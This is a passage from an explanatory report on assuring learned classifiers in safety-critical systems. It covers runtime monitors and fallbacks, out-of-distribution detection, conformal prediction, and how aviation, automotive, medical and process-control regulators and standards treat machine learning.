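The assumptions about the physical world can also fail. If ice reduces braking from 8 to 2 metres per second squared, the highest safe speed halves, and a monitor that still uses 8 will switch too late.

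The monitor and fallback still guarantee that the system stays within stated limits, but not that the model's decisions are correct or even useful. A bad model may trigger the fallback constantly. Hobbs and colleagues say that the method should add to designers' confidence in the main controller but can't entirely replace it. The method has a large practical advantage over plots and network proofs, because developers don't have to verify the monitor and fallback again when they retrain the model.

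In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the fallback too. In one of their case studies, neural networks provably avoid collisions within groups of F-16s, although the networks occasionally output unsafe commands. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex to limit the authority of learned systems that are too complex to verify completely.

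### Four ways to recognise an unfamiliar input

A monitor that watches speed and distance can work out from physics when to intervene. For a classifier of images or crash signals, there is often no such calculation, and the monitor has to judge whether an input resembles the training data. There are four common approaches:

- A range check declines if any single input is above its highest or below its lowest recorded value.
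- A hull check declines outside the convex hull of the data.
- A distance check declines if the nearest training example is too far away. Density checks are close relatives, which estimate how common such inputs are and decline when the estimate is too low.
- An ensemble check trains several models on the same data and declines when they disagree.

The table shows how they apply to the reactor. We assume that records fill both patches, that a difference of 10 °C counts as much as a difference of 1 bar, and that the distance check declines to decide beyond a distance of 1 bar. The ensemble consists of rules A and B.

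| Check | 110 °C, 12 bar | 185 °C, 9.5 bar | 0 °C, 5 bar (broken thermometer) | 99 °C, 5 bar (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Accepts | Accepts | Declines | Declines |
| Convex hull | Declines | Accepts | Declines | Declines |
| Distance | Declines | Declines | Declines | Accepts |
| Ensemble | Declines | Declines | Accepts | Accepts |

All four methods decline to decide on the cold vessel. But 60% of the rectangle that the range check accepts contains no data, as does 42% of the hull, so both checks can accept unfamiliar inputs. When there are many input variables, the hull check instead rejects nearly everything, because new examples almost never fall inside the hull. The ensemble accepts the broken thermometer because both of its rules keep the reactor running there, but their agreement shows only that they extrapolate alike. An ensemble can also reject too many familiar inputs.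 Pairs of the image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained disagreed on 16% of ordinary photographs, so a monitor that rejects an image whenever such a pair disagrees would reject about one ordinary photograph in six.

The distance check does best here, but only because the inputs are two sensor readings in units that make distance meaningful. Distances between pixel values are of little use for images, so researchers measure distance between the features a network computes internally. The National Academies report explains that even this distance can miss a new kind of object, because a network learns only the features it needs for its training task.

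*Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) describes a network that was trained to recognise six of the ten classes in a standard collection of small photographs and then given images from the other four. Most of the unfamiliar images stayed near the centre of the feature space, from which training had pulled the known classes outwards, rather than landing far outside those classes. Many of the rest landed among the known classes. Dietterich reports that networks trained on far more varied images have brought major improvements, but that no method can guarantee to detect everything new.

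### Can a detector learn what it has never seen?

A detector that learns only from familiar examples cannot be guaranteed to separate them from unfamiliar ones. Suppose two plants have identical reactor records, with no reading at 150 °C and 9 bar. In one plant this reading is rare but normal, and in the other it is the first sign of a blocked outlet. A detector that learns from these records will treat the reading the same way in both plants, so it will be wrong in one of them.

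In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove theorems about when a system can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs. They call detection learnable for a set of situations if some algorithm's error approaches the lowest achievable error in every one of them as the number of familiar examples grows. If the set contains all possible situations, detection is not learnable, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap. Even when the set excludes such overlap, fully connected neural networks can learn detection if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

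Digital sensors have finitely many readings, so the reactor formally meets this condition. Finiteness presumably helps because the detector can eventually encounter every familiar reading that matters and reject the rest. This might be feasible with 16.8 million readings, but with 52 inputs nobody could collect enough readings.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find these results too pessimistic for practice, although they prove that the absence of overlap alone is not enough. Their positive results need further assumptions, such as a gap of at least some known width between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Their procedure accepts an input only if it would be familiar in every situation consistent with the records. With a known gap, it accepts exactly those inputs that lie within the gap's width of a record. This is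 the earlier distance check, with a guarantee that it never accepts an unfamiliar input.

The guarantee requires far more records as the number of inputs grows. Suppose the gap is a tenth of each sensor's range and familiar readings can occur anywhere in the input space. With two inputs, one record in each of 225 small cells is enough for the detector to recognise every familiar reading. With 30 inputs, the same calculation gives about 10^52 cells. Real data occupy far less of the space, which is probably why detectors often work reasonably well.

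It is also hard to know that the gap exists. A team can keep some unusual inputs out of training and measure how many the detector catches. The National Academies report notes that the result is valid only if those inputs represent the novelties that will appear later, which nobody can check before deployment. Engineers who collect examples of a new hazard will also usually want to train the model on them, which means the hazard is no longer new to the model.

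### Conformal prediction, with nineteen readings

Conformal prediction lets the classifier return a set of classes rather than testing whether the input is familiar. It limits how often the set omits the correct class. If the set contains both "keep running" and "shut down", the system declines to decide.

The version that Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, analyses needs some labelled examples that the classifier hasn't trained on. Suppose the engineers set aside 19 reactor readings and note the probability that the classifier gives to the correct decision for each. The three lowest values are 0.20, 0.35 and 0.60. For a new reading, they give each possible class y a value

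p_y = (number of the 19 values that are no higher than the probability of y, plus 1) / 20

and keep every class for which p_y exceeds the chosen error rate, here 10%.

If the classifier gives "shut down" a probability of 0.9 and "keep running" 0.1, none of the 19 values is as low as 0.1. "Keep running" therefore gets 1/20, or 5%, so the engineers drop that class and the reactor shuts down. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, two values are no higher than 0.4 and three are no higher than 0.6. "Keep running" then gets 15% and "shut down" gets 20%, so both classes stay in the set and the system declines to decide.

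The set is guaranteed to omit the correct class at most 10% of the time. This holds for any classifier, however bad, because the correct class of the new reading is equally likely to take any place in the ranking with the other 19. But the new reading must come from the same source as those 19, so the guarantee does not cover unfamiliar inputs, which are the ones the Siemens group worried about.

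The 10% is a share of all readings, including those on which the system declines to decide. A set with both classes can never be wrong, so all the errors occur when the system does decide. If it declines on half of the readings, up to 20% of its decisions may be wrong.

Very low error rates take as many examples as ordinary testing does. With n examples, the smallest possible value is 1/(n + 1). The 40 airbag series are therefore too few to justify dropping a class at an error rate below 2.4%, and reaching the rate of one in 91,000 from the earlier calculation would take at least 90,999 examples.

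### On average, or at each input?

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how much a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. The predictions can be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25. If those patients make up 4% of the total, the doctor can still reach 95% by being right for 99% of the others. The young patients have no way of knowing that the 95% figure doesn't apply to them.

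Coverage at each input would rule this out. It requires a 95% chance of a correct statement for each particular patient or reading. The Siemens group wanted something close to this, but with certainty instead of a probability. Barber and colleagues restate a proof that no useful method can achieve coverage at each input without assumptions about how the data arise. For a quantity such as blood pressure, the predicted range would have to be infinitely wide on average at almost every input.

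Vovk proves the matching result for classifiers. At almost every input whose exact value has probability zero, each class must be in the set at least 95% of the time. With two classes, both must be in the set at least 90% of the time, so a system that declines whenever the set contains both would rarely decide. This is because the records almost certainly don't contain that exact input, so they can't rule out an abrupt change in the right answer there.

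Collecting repeated examples of each exact reading would avoid the problem. With 19 examples for each of the reactor's 16.8 million digital readings, the calculation could use only the examples that match a given reading and reach a 5% error rate at every reading. That would take about 320 million labelled examples for just two sensors.

Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, coverage for every group that makes up at least a given share of the population, but it is nearly as hard to meet. To ensure 95% coverage for every group of at least 10%, essentially no method does better than the crude solution of demanding 99.5% for everyone, which makes the predictions much vaguer. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) continues the search for weaker requirements that are still useful.

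Guarantees are possible for groups chosen in advance, such as men under 25 or cold starts, if each group has enough examples. Vovk also describes a version with a separate guarantee for each class. An airbag maker could use it to set different limits for needless firing and missed firing.

The impossibility applies to methods that assume nothing about the data. A monotonicity constraint, for example, rules out many abrupt changes if it is true. A guarantee at each input must therefore come at least partly from knowledge of the reactor, and the Siemens group looked for it there.

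### The monitor is a classifier too

A monitor sorts inputs into "let the model act" and "hand over", so it has its own decision boundary. If the monitor is another neural network, it has the same problem as the model it monitors. The National Academies report gives the example of a car that uses computer vision to check for fog. If the vision system makes a mistake, the car may classify itself as within its operational design domain when it isn't.

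The design helps most when the monitor's boundary is much simpler than the model's. Bansal and colleagues describe an obstacle detector that uses laser measurements and a conventional algorithm. At distance x, it is guaranteed to detect any obstacle at least kx + b tall, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres, the detector is guaranteed to find a 70 cm obstacle from 50 metres away, but a 30 cm one only from 10 metres. By the braking formula, the car could drive at 102 km/h if it had to stop only for the taller obstacle, and at 46 km/h if it had to stop for both. For obstacles under 20 cm, there is no guarantee at any speed. This boundary is known in advance, much as the Siemens group demanded, but it belongs to a small component that decides only whether something is there.

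### When the fallback does more harm than the model

That earlier design, Perception Simplex, falls back on a full stop, which Bansal and colleagues criticise as too conservative. On a busy motorway, a full stop can also be dangerous. Suppose that in a million hours of driving, a learned model makes 20 dangerous errors, each with a 50% chance of injuring someone, which gives ten injuries. Suppose also that a monitor catches 90% of the errors but orders a needless stop once every 1,000 hours, and that 2% of all stops cause an injury because the car behind can't brake in time.

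| Source of injuries per million hours | No monitor | Monitor with full stop | Monitor with gentler fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors that nobody catches | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Stops after real errors | 0 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Stops after false alarms | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 21.4 | 2.0 |

The monitor more than doubles the injuries, although it catches 90% of the errors. Of its 1,018 stops, 18 follow real errors and 1,000 follow false alarms.

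If the monitor checks ten times a second, one false alarm in 1,000 hours is only one in 36 million checks. If every alarm triggers a full stop, the monitor would reduce injuries only if it raised fewer than one false alarm in about 2,300 hours. The last column shows the injuries if the car instead slows down and pulls over, assuming that 0.1% of these manoeuvres injure someone. This results in about 91% fewer injuries than the full stop, with the same monitor. Keeping the full stop but eliminating every false alarm would reduce injuries slightly more, to 1.4.

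Bansal and colleagues also reduce needless stops by giving the learned model a second attempt. When the monitor rejects an action, it sends the violated limits back to the model, and the model generates a new action. The car stops only if the monitor rejects that one too. If a system can't stop, designers can sometimes find another safe state. Hobbs and colleagues mention aeroplanes that circle clear of obstacles and spacecraft that wait in a safe orbit.

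An airbag has no safe state to fall back on and hardly any time to decide. If its monitor flags the signals of a crash as unfamiliar, declining to decide means not firing. This prevents needless inflation, but it leaves people unprotected in severe crashes that differ from the 40 standardised series, as real crashes often will. The maker could instead hand unfamiliar crashes to a simple rule, such as firing when the deceleration stays above a threshold for a few milliseconds. That rule would still have to decide whether to fire where there are no data, and the maker would need to know what it does there and why that is right.

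## What do regulators and standards ask for in each sector?

A regulator usually has to accept the safety evidence for an aircraft or medical device that contains a learned classifier before the manufacturer can sell it. The main rules in the Siemens group's four sectors require parts of what the group wanted, but only over a limited set of inputs, so nobody has to know the classifier's decision at every input. The sectors limit the inputs in very different ways.

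### Failure rates for hardware, methods for software

Safety engineers usually assign each function a level according to the harm its failure could cause, and most levels come with a maximum failure rate. IEC 61508, the basic standard behind process control, uses safety integrity levels (SIL), and ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL). The table shows the usual targets, but levels in the same row are not equivalent.

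| Level | Aircraft systems, per flight hour | IEC 61508, continuous use, per hour | IEC 61508, per demand | ISO 26262, hardware, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | Below 10^-9 (catastrophic) | 10^-9 to 10^-8 (SIL 4) | 10^-5 to 10^-4 (SIL 4) | Below 10^-8 (ASIL D) |
| Second | Below 10^-7 (hazardous) | 10^-8 to 10^-7 (SIL 3) | 10^-4 to 10^-3 (SIL 3) | Below 10^-7 (ASIL C) |
| Third | Below 10^-5 (major) | 10^-7 to 10^-6 (SIL 2) | 10^-3 to 10^-2 (SIL 2) | Below 10^-7, recommended (ASIL B) |
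| Fourth | Below 10^-3 (minor) | 10^-6 to 10^-5 (SIL 1) | 10^-2 to 10^-1 (SIL 1) | No target (ASIL A) |

Engineers calculate these rates mainly from the known failure rates of hardware parts. Software doesn't wear out, and nobody can show by testing that it meets the strictest rates, so the standards prescribe development methods instead. Typically, engineers write down what the program must do, trace each piece of code to one of these requirements, and test until every part of the code has run.

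Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why learned classifiers don't fit this method. Nobody can trace an individual weight in a neural network to a requirement. Every neuron also takes part in every decision to some degree, so one test can achieve 100% coverage of the code. For example, a test of the reactor's network at 150 °C and 5 bar would achieve full coverage without showing how the network classifies the cold vessel.

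The National Academies describe a learned component's specification as, in effect, its training data, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, that the right response between two training points lies between the responses at those points. This may be reasonable for a predicted pressure. It helps much less with the reactor's classifier, because there is no response between "keep running" and "shut down", and smoothness doesn't determine where between the training points the decision should change.

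The National Academies report's most important finding is that the machine learning and safety engineering communities have different methods, standards and cultures, which they must reconcile. To show the size of the gap, the report compares a 5% error rate, excellent on a well-known image recognition test, with the failure rates below 10^-9 that safety standards allow engineers to claim for critical subsystems.

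The gap is real, but the 5% is a share of images, while the strictest targets in the table are rates per hour. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a 5% error rate means 1,800 wrong classifications an hour. A car might react wrongly only after misreading the same object in 20 consecutive images. If the errors were independent, the chance of this in any given 20 images would be about 10^-26. In practice the errors are far from independent, because an object that confuses the network in one image will probably confuse it in the next. How close a vision system comes to the required rate therefore depends on how its errors cluster, which the 5% figure doesn't measure.

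The National Academies conclude that developers must redesign learned components to maintain a verified level of accuracy under all intended operating conditions. This is a weaker requirement than the Siemens group's, because a component could be 99.9% accurate in every scenario without its developers knowing which inputs it gets wrong.

### What Europe's aviation regulator expects

The most detailed text comes from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency. Its *Concept Paper Issue 02* (2024) covers machine learning that assists people or shares tasks with them under their oversight. It describes the evidence EASA is likely to expect from manufacturers, though it isn't law. Manufacturers first have to define the operational design domain of the learned component, for example by ranges of altitude, visibility and time of day. Most of the other objectives apply within that domain.

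| Objective | What the manufacturer has to do | Property it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|
| DM-07 | Verify that the data are complete, representative and correct | Correct |
| LM-04 and LM-14 | State how much worse the model could do on new data, then check this with test data | Correct, on average |
| LM-07 | Show that the training process is reproducible | Repeatable |
| LM-11 | Analyse how changes in the training data or random starting values affect the result | Repeatable |
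| LM-12 | Verify over the whole domain that the model is stable when inputs fluctuate, for example through sensor noise | Known in advance, partly |
| LM-13 | Test adverse conditions, inputs from outside the domain and deliberately misleading inputs | Known in advance and correct, at the tested inputs |
| IMP-06 | Verify that converting the model for the aircraft's computer hasn't harmed its properties | Repeatable |

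Repeatability gets the most thorough treatment. EASA won't yet accept models that continue to learn in service, so the same version decides throughout. LM-07 and LM-11 also cover whether retraining would give a similar model, which addresses the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described. EASA also warns that graphics processors need new guidance, partly because the order of their operations can vary.

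LM-12 comes closest to the Siemens demand because, read literally, it requires a statement about every input in the domain. However, EASA expects manufacturers to meet it with selected cases, including normal conditions and extreme combinations. For LM-13, EASA calls formal methods promising but, as of 2024, limited to small regions. A stable decision can still be wrong, as can one that is proven robust.

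### Counting boxes and limiting the average error

EASA suggests checking that data are complete by dividing the input space into boxes and counting the examples in each. This is like the earlier cell count for the airbag, except that operating conditions define the boxes instead of raw inputs. Suppose a landing system's camera images vary with distance, approach angle, height, time of day and visibility. Dividing each condition into ten steps gives 100,000 boxes, which a manufacturer could perhaps fill with the help of simulation, whereas boxes defined by pixel values would be far too numerous to fill.

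However, two images in the same box can differ greatly, and EASA notes that nobody can list every possible background. An example in every box therefore doesn't establish the decision for every image, though it gives good grounds for expecting similar performance across the domain.

The objective on generalisation, LM-04, requires a limit on the difference between the error rate during development and in operation. For a model trained on N examples, EASA gives this formula:

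G < √[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

G is the difference, δ is the accepted chance that the difference exceeds the limit, and d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a family of models is. For straight boundaries in a plane, d is 3. With 400 reactor records and δ = 5%, the formula limits G to 22 percentage points.

The formula quickly becomes impractical for neural networks. If d is 13,000, about the number of parameters in one of the ACAS Xu networks, reducing the limit to one percentage point would take about 1.6 billion training examples. EASA concedes that such limits are often too loose for large models, and suggests a large separate test set instead. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 independent test examples are enough for a one-point limit at the same confidence, whatever the model.

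Both calculations assume that the inputs in operation come from the same source as the data, and both limit only an average. One percentage point is also ten million times 10^-9. The objective can expose a model that has memorised its training data, but meeting it can't justify using a model where a single error would be catastrophic.

### The most dangerous functions are excluded

Aviation software has assurance levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, through B (hazardous) and C (major) to D (minor). At first, EASA will accept models trained on labelled examples only at levels C and D, and models trained without labels only at level D. The Siemens group proposed well-defined behaviour as the condition for using learned classifiers in safety-related functions, but EASA does not yet have a condition that would admit them at levels A and B.

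The exclusion is only as reliable as the rating of each function. Boeing rated MCAS "major" on the assumption that pilots would respond in time, and that rating normally corresponds to level C. EASA is prepared to consider a learned function with the same rating.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about the whole system into requirements for the learned component, including how to define that component's domain. A narrow domain makes the objectives easier to meet but leaves more situations in which something else has to take over.

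EASA is turning its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to each area of aviation. The comment period for the first proposal closed in March 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. As of September, EASA had published neither its responses nor the second proposal.

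EASA (2026) released *Proposed Issue 03* of the concept paper for comment until August 2026. It extends the guidance to symbolic AI, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error), and advanced automation that may operate with no person present. Having no person present would lower r, the chance that a wrong decision is corrected.

The general approach hasn't changed. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes AI assurance as evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". It adds that engineers may find it hard to describe learned behaviour fully in requirements. The pilots' association ECA takes a position closer to the Siemens group's. As quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it considers "black box" systems unsuitable if people can't understand or track their decision-making.

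### The FAA and the joint standard

The FAA has so far worked from individual applications instead of writing general rules first. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early application, for a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. The FAA and Collins treated it as a level D function because the pilot can reject the suggestion. The network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so engineers can presumably calculate the right answer for any input. Few learned classifiers have such a reference to check against. One of the paper's authors works for Collins, so this account comes partly from the applicant.

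In meetings with manufacturers, the FAA has listed six characteristics of a trained model for which it expects requirements and evidence:

- precision, or how closely its outputs match the expected ones in the data
- behaviour inside and outside the operational design domain
- expected error in use
- confidence in the calculated output
- sensitivity to small changes in the input
- completeness of the data over the valid input values

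The FAA calls any output for an input outside the domain "unintended behaviour", even if the output is correct. For example, shutting down the cold vessel is the right decision, but it would count as unintended if the reactor classifier's domain contained only the two recorded patches. The definition makes sense if another component handles everything outside the domain, as in the runtime assurance designs described earlier.

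How hard it is to meet the data completeness requirement will depend largely on how finely the FAA wants manufacturers to divide the domain. Nobody could supply data for every valid combination of 30 inputs at ten steps each. Covering a few operating conditions would be a modest requirement, similar to EASA's box count.

The two regulators may eventually converge on a joint standard. Since 2019, a committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has been writing guidelines for machine learning in aviation, to be published as ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft, and SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. That month, EUROCAE's annual report (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development. Additional supporting information is not due until June 2027, according to EUROCAE's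 *WG-114*.

The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee hasn't agreed on guidance for A and B. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is also concerned about the draft's emphasis on how developers build a model, and wants more evaluation of the finished model. The Siemens group's approach is closer to the FAA's position, since its experts inspect the finished classifier's decisions.

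### Cars: hazards without a fault

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how easily people can avoid it. The last factor, controllability, is close to r. The standard's guidance distinguishes hazards that at least 99% of drivers can normally avoid, those that 90% to 99% can avoid, and those that fewer than 90% can avoid. For a severe hazard in a common situation, moving from the easiest class to the hardest raises the required safety level from ASIL B to ASIL D. The standard thus uses the Siemens group's premise about irrevocable decisions, but applies it to each hazard instead of to the whole sector.

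ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. A camera system may have no broken part and no programming error, yet fail to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume. ISO 21448 (2022) addresses hazards of this kind, where a system operates as intended but meets a situation beyond its capabilities, and also foreseeable misuse. It sorts scenarios into four groups:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
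| Known | Keep and confirm | Reduce the risk by design or restrictions |
| Unknown | No direct action needed | Search for them and make them rare |

The bottom right cell is the closest car standards come to the Siemens argument. The cold vessel belongs there until an engineer thinks of it, and inspecting a plot of the classifier's decisions is one way to discover it. Developers have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, usually with a combination of analysis, simulation and driving, but they don't have to show that the cell is empty. A single scenario, such as a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars at dusk, also covers more images than anyone could inspect.

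The 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448 excluded established systems with well-trusted methods of design and testing, and it named airbags as an example. That exclusion seems reasonable for an airbag with conventional rules, but less clearly so for one like the Siemens group's, in which a classifier learned from 40 crash series would replace those rules.

ISO/PAS 8800, a preliminary standard published in December 2024, extends both approaches to AI in road vehicles. Developers have to derive safety requirements for the AI component, specify suitable data, and argue that the component's errors don't create an unreasonable risk for the vehicle. They can support this argument with an interpretable model, a mathematical proof, or tests and a monitor. The component therefore counts as correct if its risk is acceptable across the foreseeable scenarios, and knowing its individual decisions in advance is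 only one possible kind of evidence.

### Medicine: authorised without inspection of every decision

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges AI-enabled devices largely by their intended use and measured performance. In its draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA recommends that makers describe the model and its data, test the model on independent data, and report results for relevant groups of patients, but it doesn't ask them for the model's decision on every possible image.

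By the summer of 2025, the FDA's public list contained more than 1,200 authorised AI-enabled devices, about three quarters of them for radiology. This is clear evidence that the FDA authorises models whose decisions nobody has determined at every input, since no one could do that for a device that analyses scans.

The number of FDA authorisations shows what the agency accepts, but it is weaker evidence that the practice is safe for irrevocable decisions. Many of the devices mark suspicious areas or reorder a radiologist's work list, so someone can still correct them. Most also reached the market because their makers showed that they were substantially equivalent to an existing device. That usually doesn't require a trial like MASAI, so the number of authorisations doesn't measure how patients fared.

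The FDA can also authorise changes in advance. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan that describes the intended changes, how it will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The FDA issued its final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

Suppose a plan allows retraining if the new version finds at least 90% of the 1,000 cancers in a test set. The old version finds 920. The new one finds 50 that the old one missed but misses 45 that the old one found, for a total of 925. It passes, although 45 patients would have been better off with the old version. The FDA knew the test and the permitted kind of change in advance, but not what the new version would decide.

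### Process control: room for simple rules

Conventional shutdown systems often already meet the Siemens demand. If a pressure switch stops the reactor above 10 bar, engineers know its decision at every pressure. IEC 61508 suits this kind of logic because engineers can state the required behaviour, trace the design to it, and show that the hardware is reliable enough for its integrity level.

IEC 61508 contains little about learned classifiers. Its 2010 edition lists artificial intelligence for correcting faults as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. Engineers can depart from that recommendation if they justify it, so it isn't a ban. The entry also concerns fault correction, so it doesn't clearly apply to a classifier that decides when to shut a system down. The National Academies report that the international standards committee for AI acknowledges that many current safety standards don't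 directly consider machine learning and that some forbid certain uses.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) begins to fill the gap. It is a technical report, so it offers information instead of requirements. It divides AI technology into three classes:

- Class I, which engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards
- Class II, which doesn't fully fit those standards but for which other methods can establish the necessary properties
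- Class III, for which no known set of methods is enough

The report also considers how a system uses the technology. An AI component that makes the safety decision needs more scrutiny than one that only adjusts production while a separate system provides protection. A submodel with two inputs and a complete plot might well belong to Class I. A small network with proofs for its whole input range might belong to Class II, and a large image network that makes the safety decision alone could belong to Class III. These placements are judgements, and assessors could disagree about them.

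ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, the technical specification TS 22440, which is meant to contain actual requirements. Until engineers can apply such requirements, they have a strong incentive to leave the shutdown decision to conventional logic and use learned models elsewhere in the plant.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies across sectors. Its Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their life. Providers must declare the systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup or fail-safe plans.

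The word "appropriate" leaves the required level to technical standards and the circumstances of each use. Consistent performance is also a weaker requirement than a repeatable decision, as the example of the retrained cancer detector shows. The article does not require anyone to know individual decisions in advance.

Article 15 doesn't apply directly to most AI in aircraft and cars. Instead, the EU has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes the rules for those sectors, and NPA 2025-07 is part of that work. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed the duties for other high-risk systems to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products and 2 December 2027 for the rest.

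### Why the sectors differ

| Sector and closest text | Repeatable | Known in advance | Correct | Over which inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation: EASA's *Issue 02* | Yes, with a fixed model and reproducible training | Partly, through stability checks at selected cases | On average, and for each stated requirement | The declared domain, with some tests outside it |
| Cars: ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Only as far as the safety argument needs it | Hazardous scenarios, as far as developers can find them | Acceptable remaining risk | Foreseeable scenarios and a search for others |
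| Medicine: FDA guidance | Within one version, though plans permit changes | No | On average, including groups of patients | The intended patients and equipment |
| Process control: IEC 61508 | Yes, for conventional logic | Yes, for conventional logic | As specified, with a maximum hardware failure rate | All specified conditions |
| Several sectors: EU AI Act, Article 15 | Consistent performance only | No | Appropriate accuracy | The intended use |

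Requirements differ between sectors partly because some errors can't be undone. A radiologist can often correct a scan classifier's mistakes, so the FDA can tolerate individual errors that EASA could not in flight controls. Aviation and car engineers also grade functions within their own sectors by how much harm a failure could do.

The number of inputs limits what a regulator can reasonably demand. A plant operator can state a rule for pressure and temperature and know its decision at every reading. If the FDA required the same for mammograms, it would have to reject every image classifier, including any that helps find more cancers. Car developers also rely on cameras, so their standards use scenario counts.

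Requirements also depend on what evidence is available. Hospitals and driverless taxi fleets can measure outcomes fairly quickly, but catastrophic airliner failures are too rare for that. EASA and the joint committee have left out levels A and B for now because they can rely on neither inspection nor statistics.

Legal history probably explains some of the remaining differences between sectors. The FDA's practice of comparing new devices with existing ones dates from a 1976 law, long before any neural networks were submitted for review, while aviation engineers inherited the practice of tracing code to written requirements. An insulin pump's decision can be as irreversible as some made in a cockpit, but its maker faces a different kind of review because the pump is a medical device.
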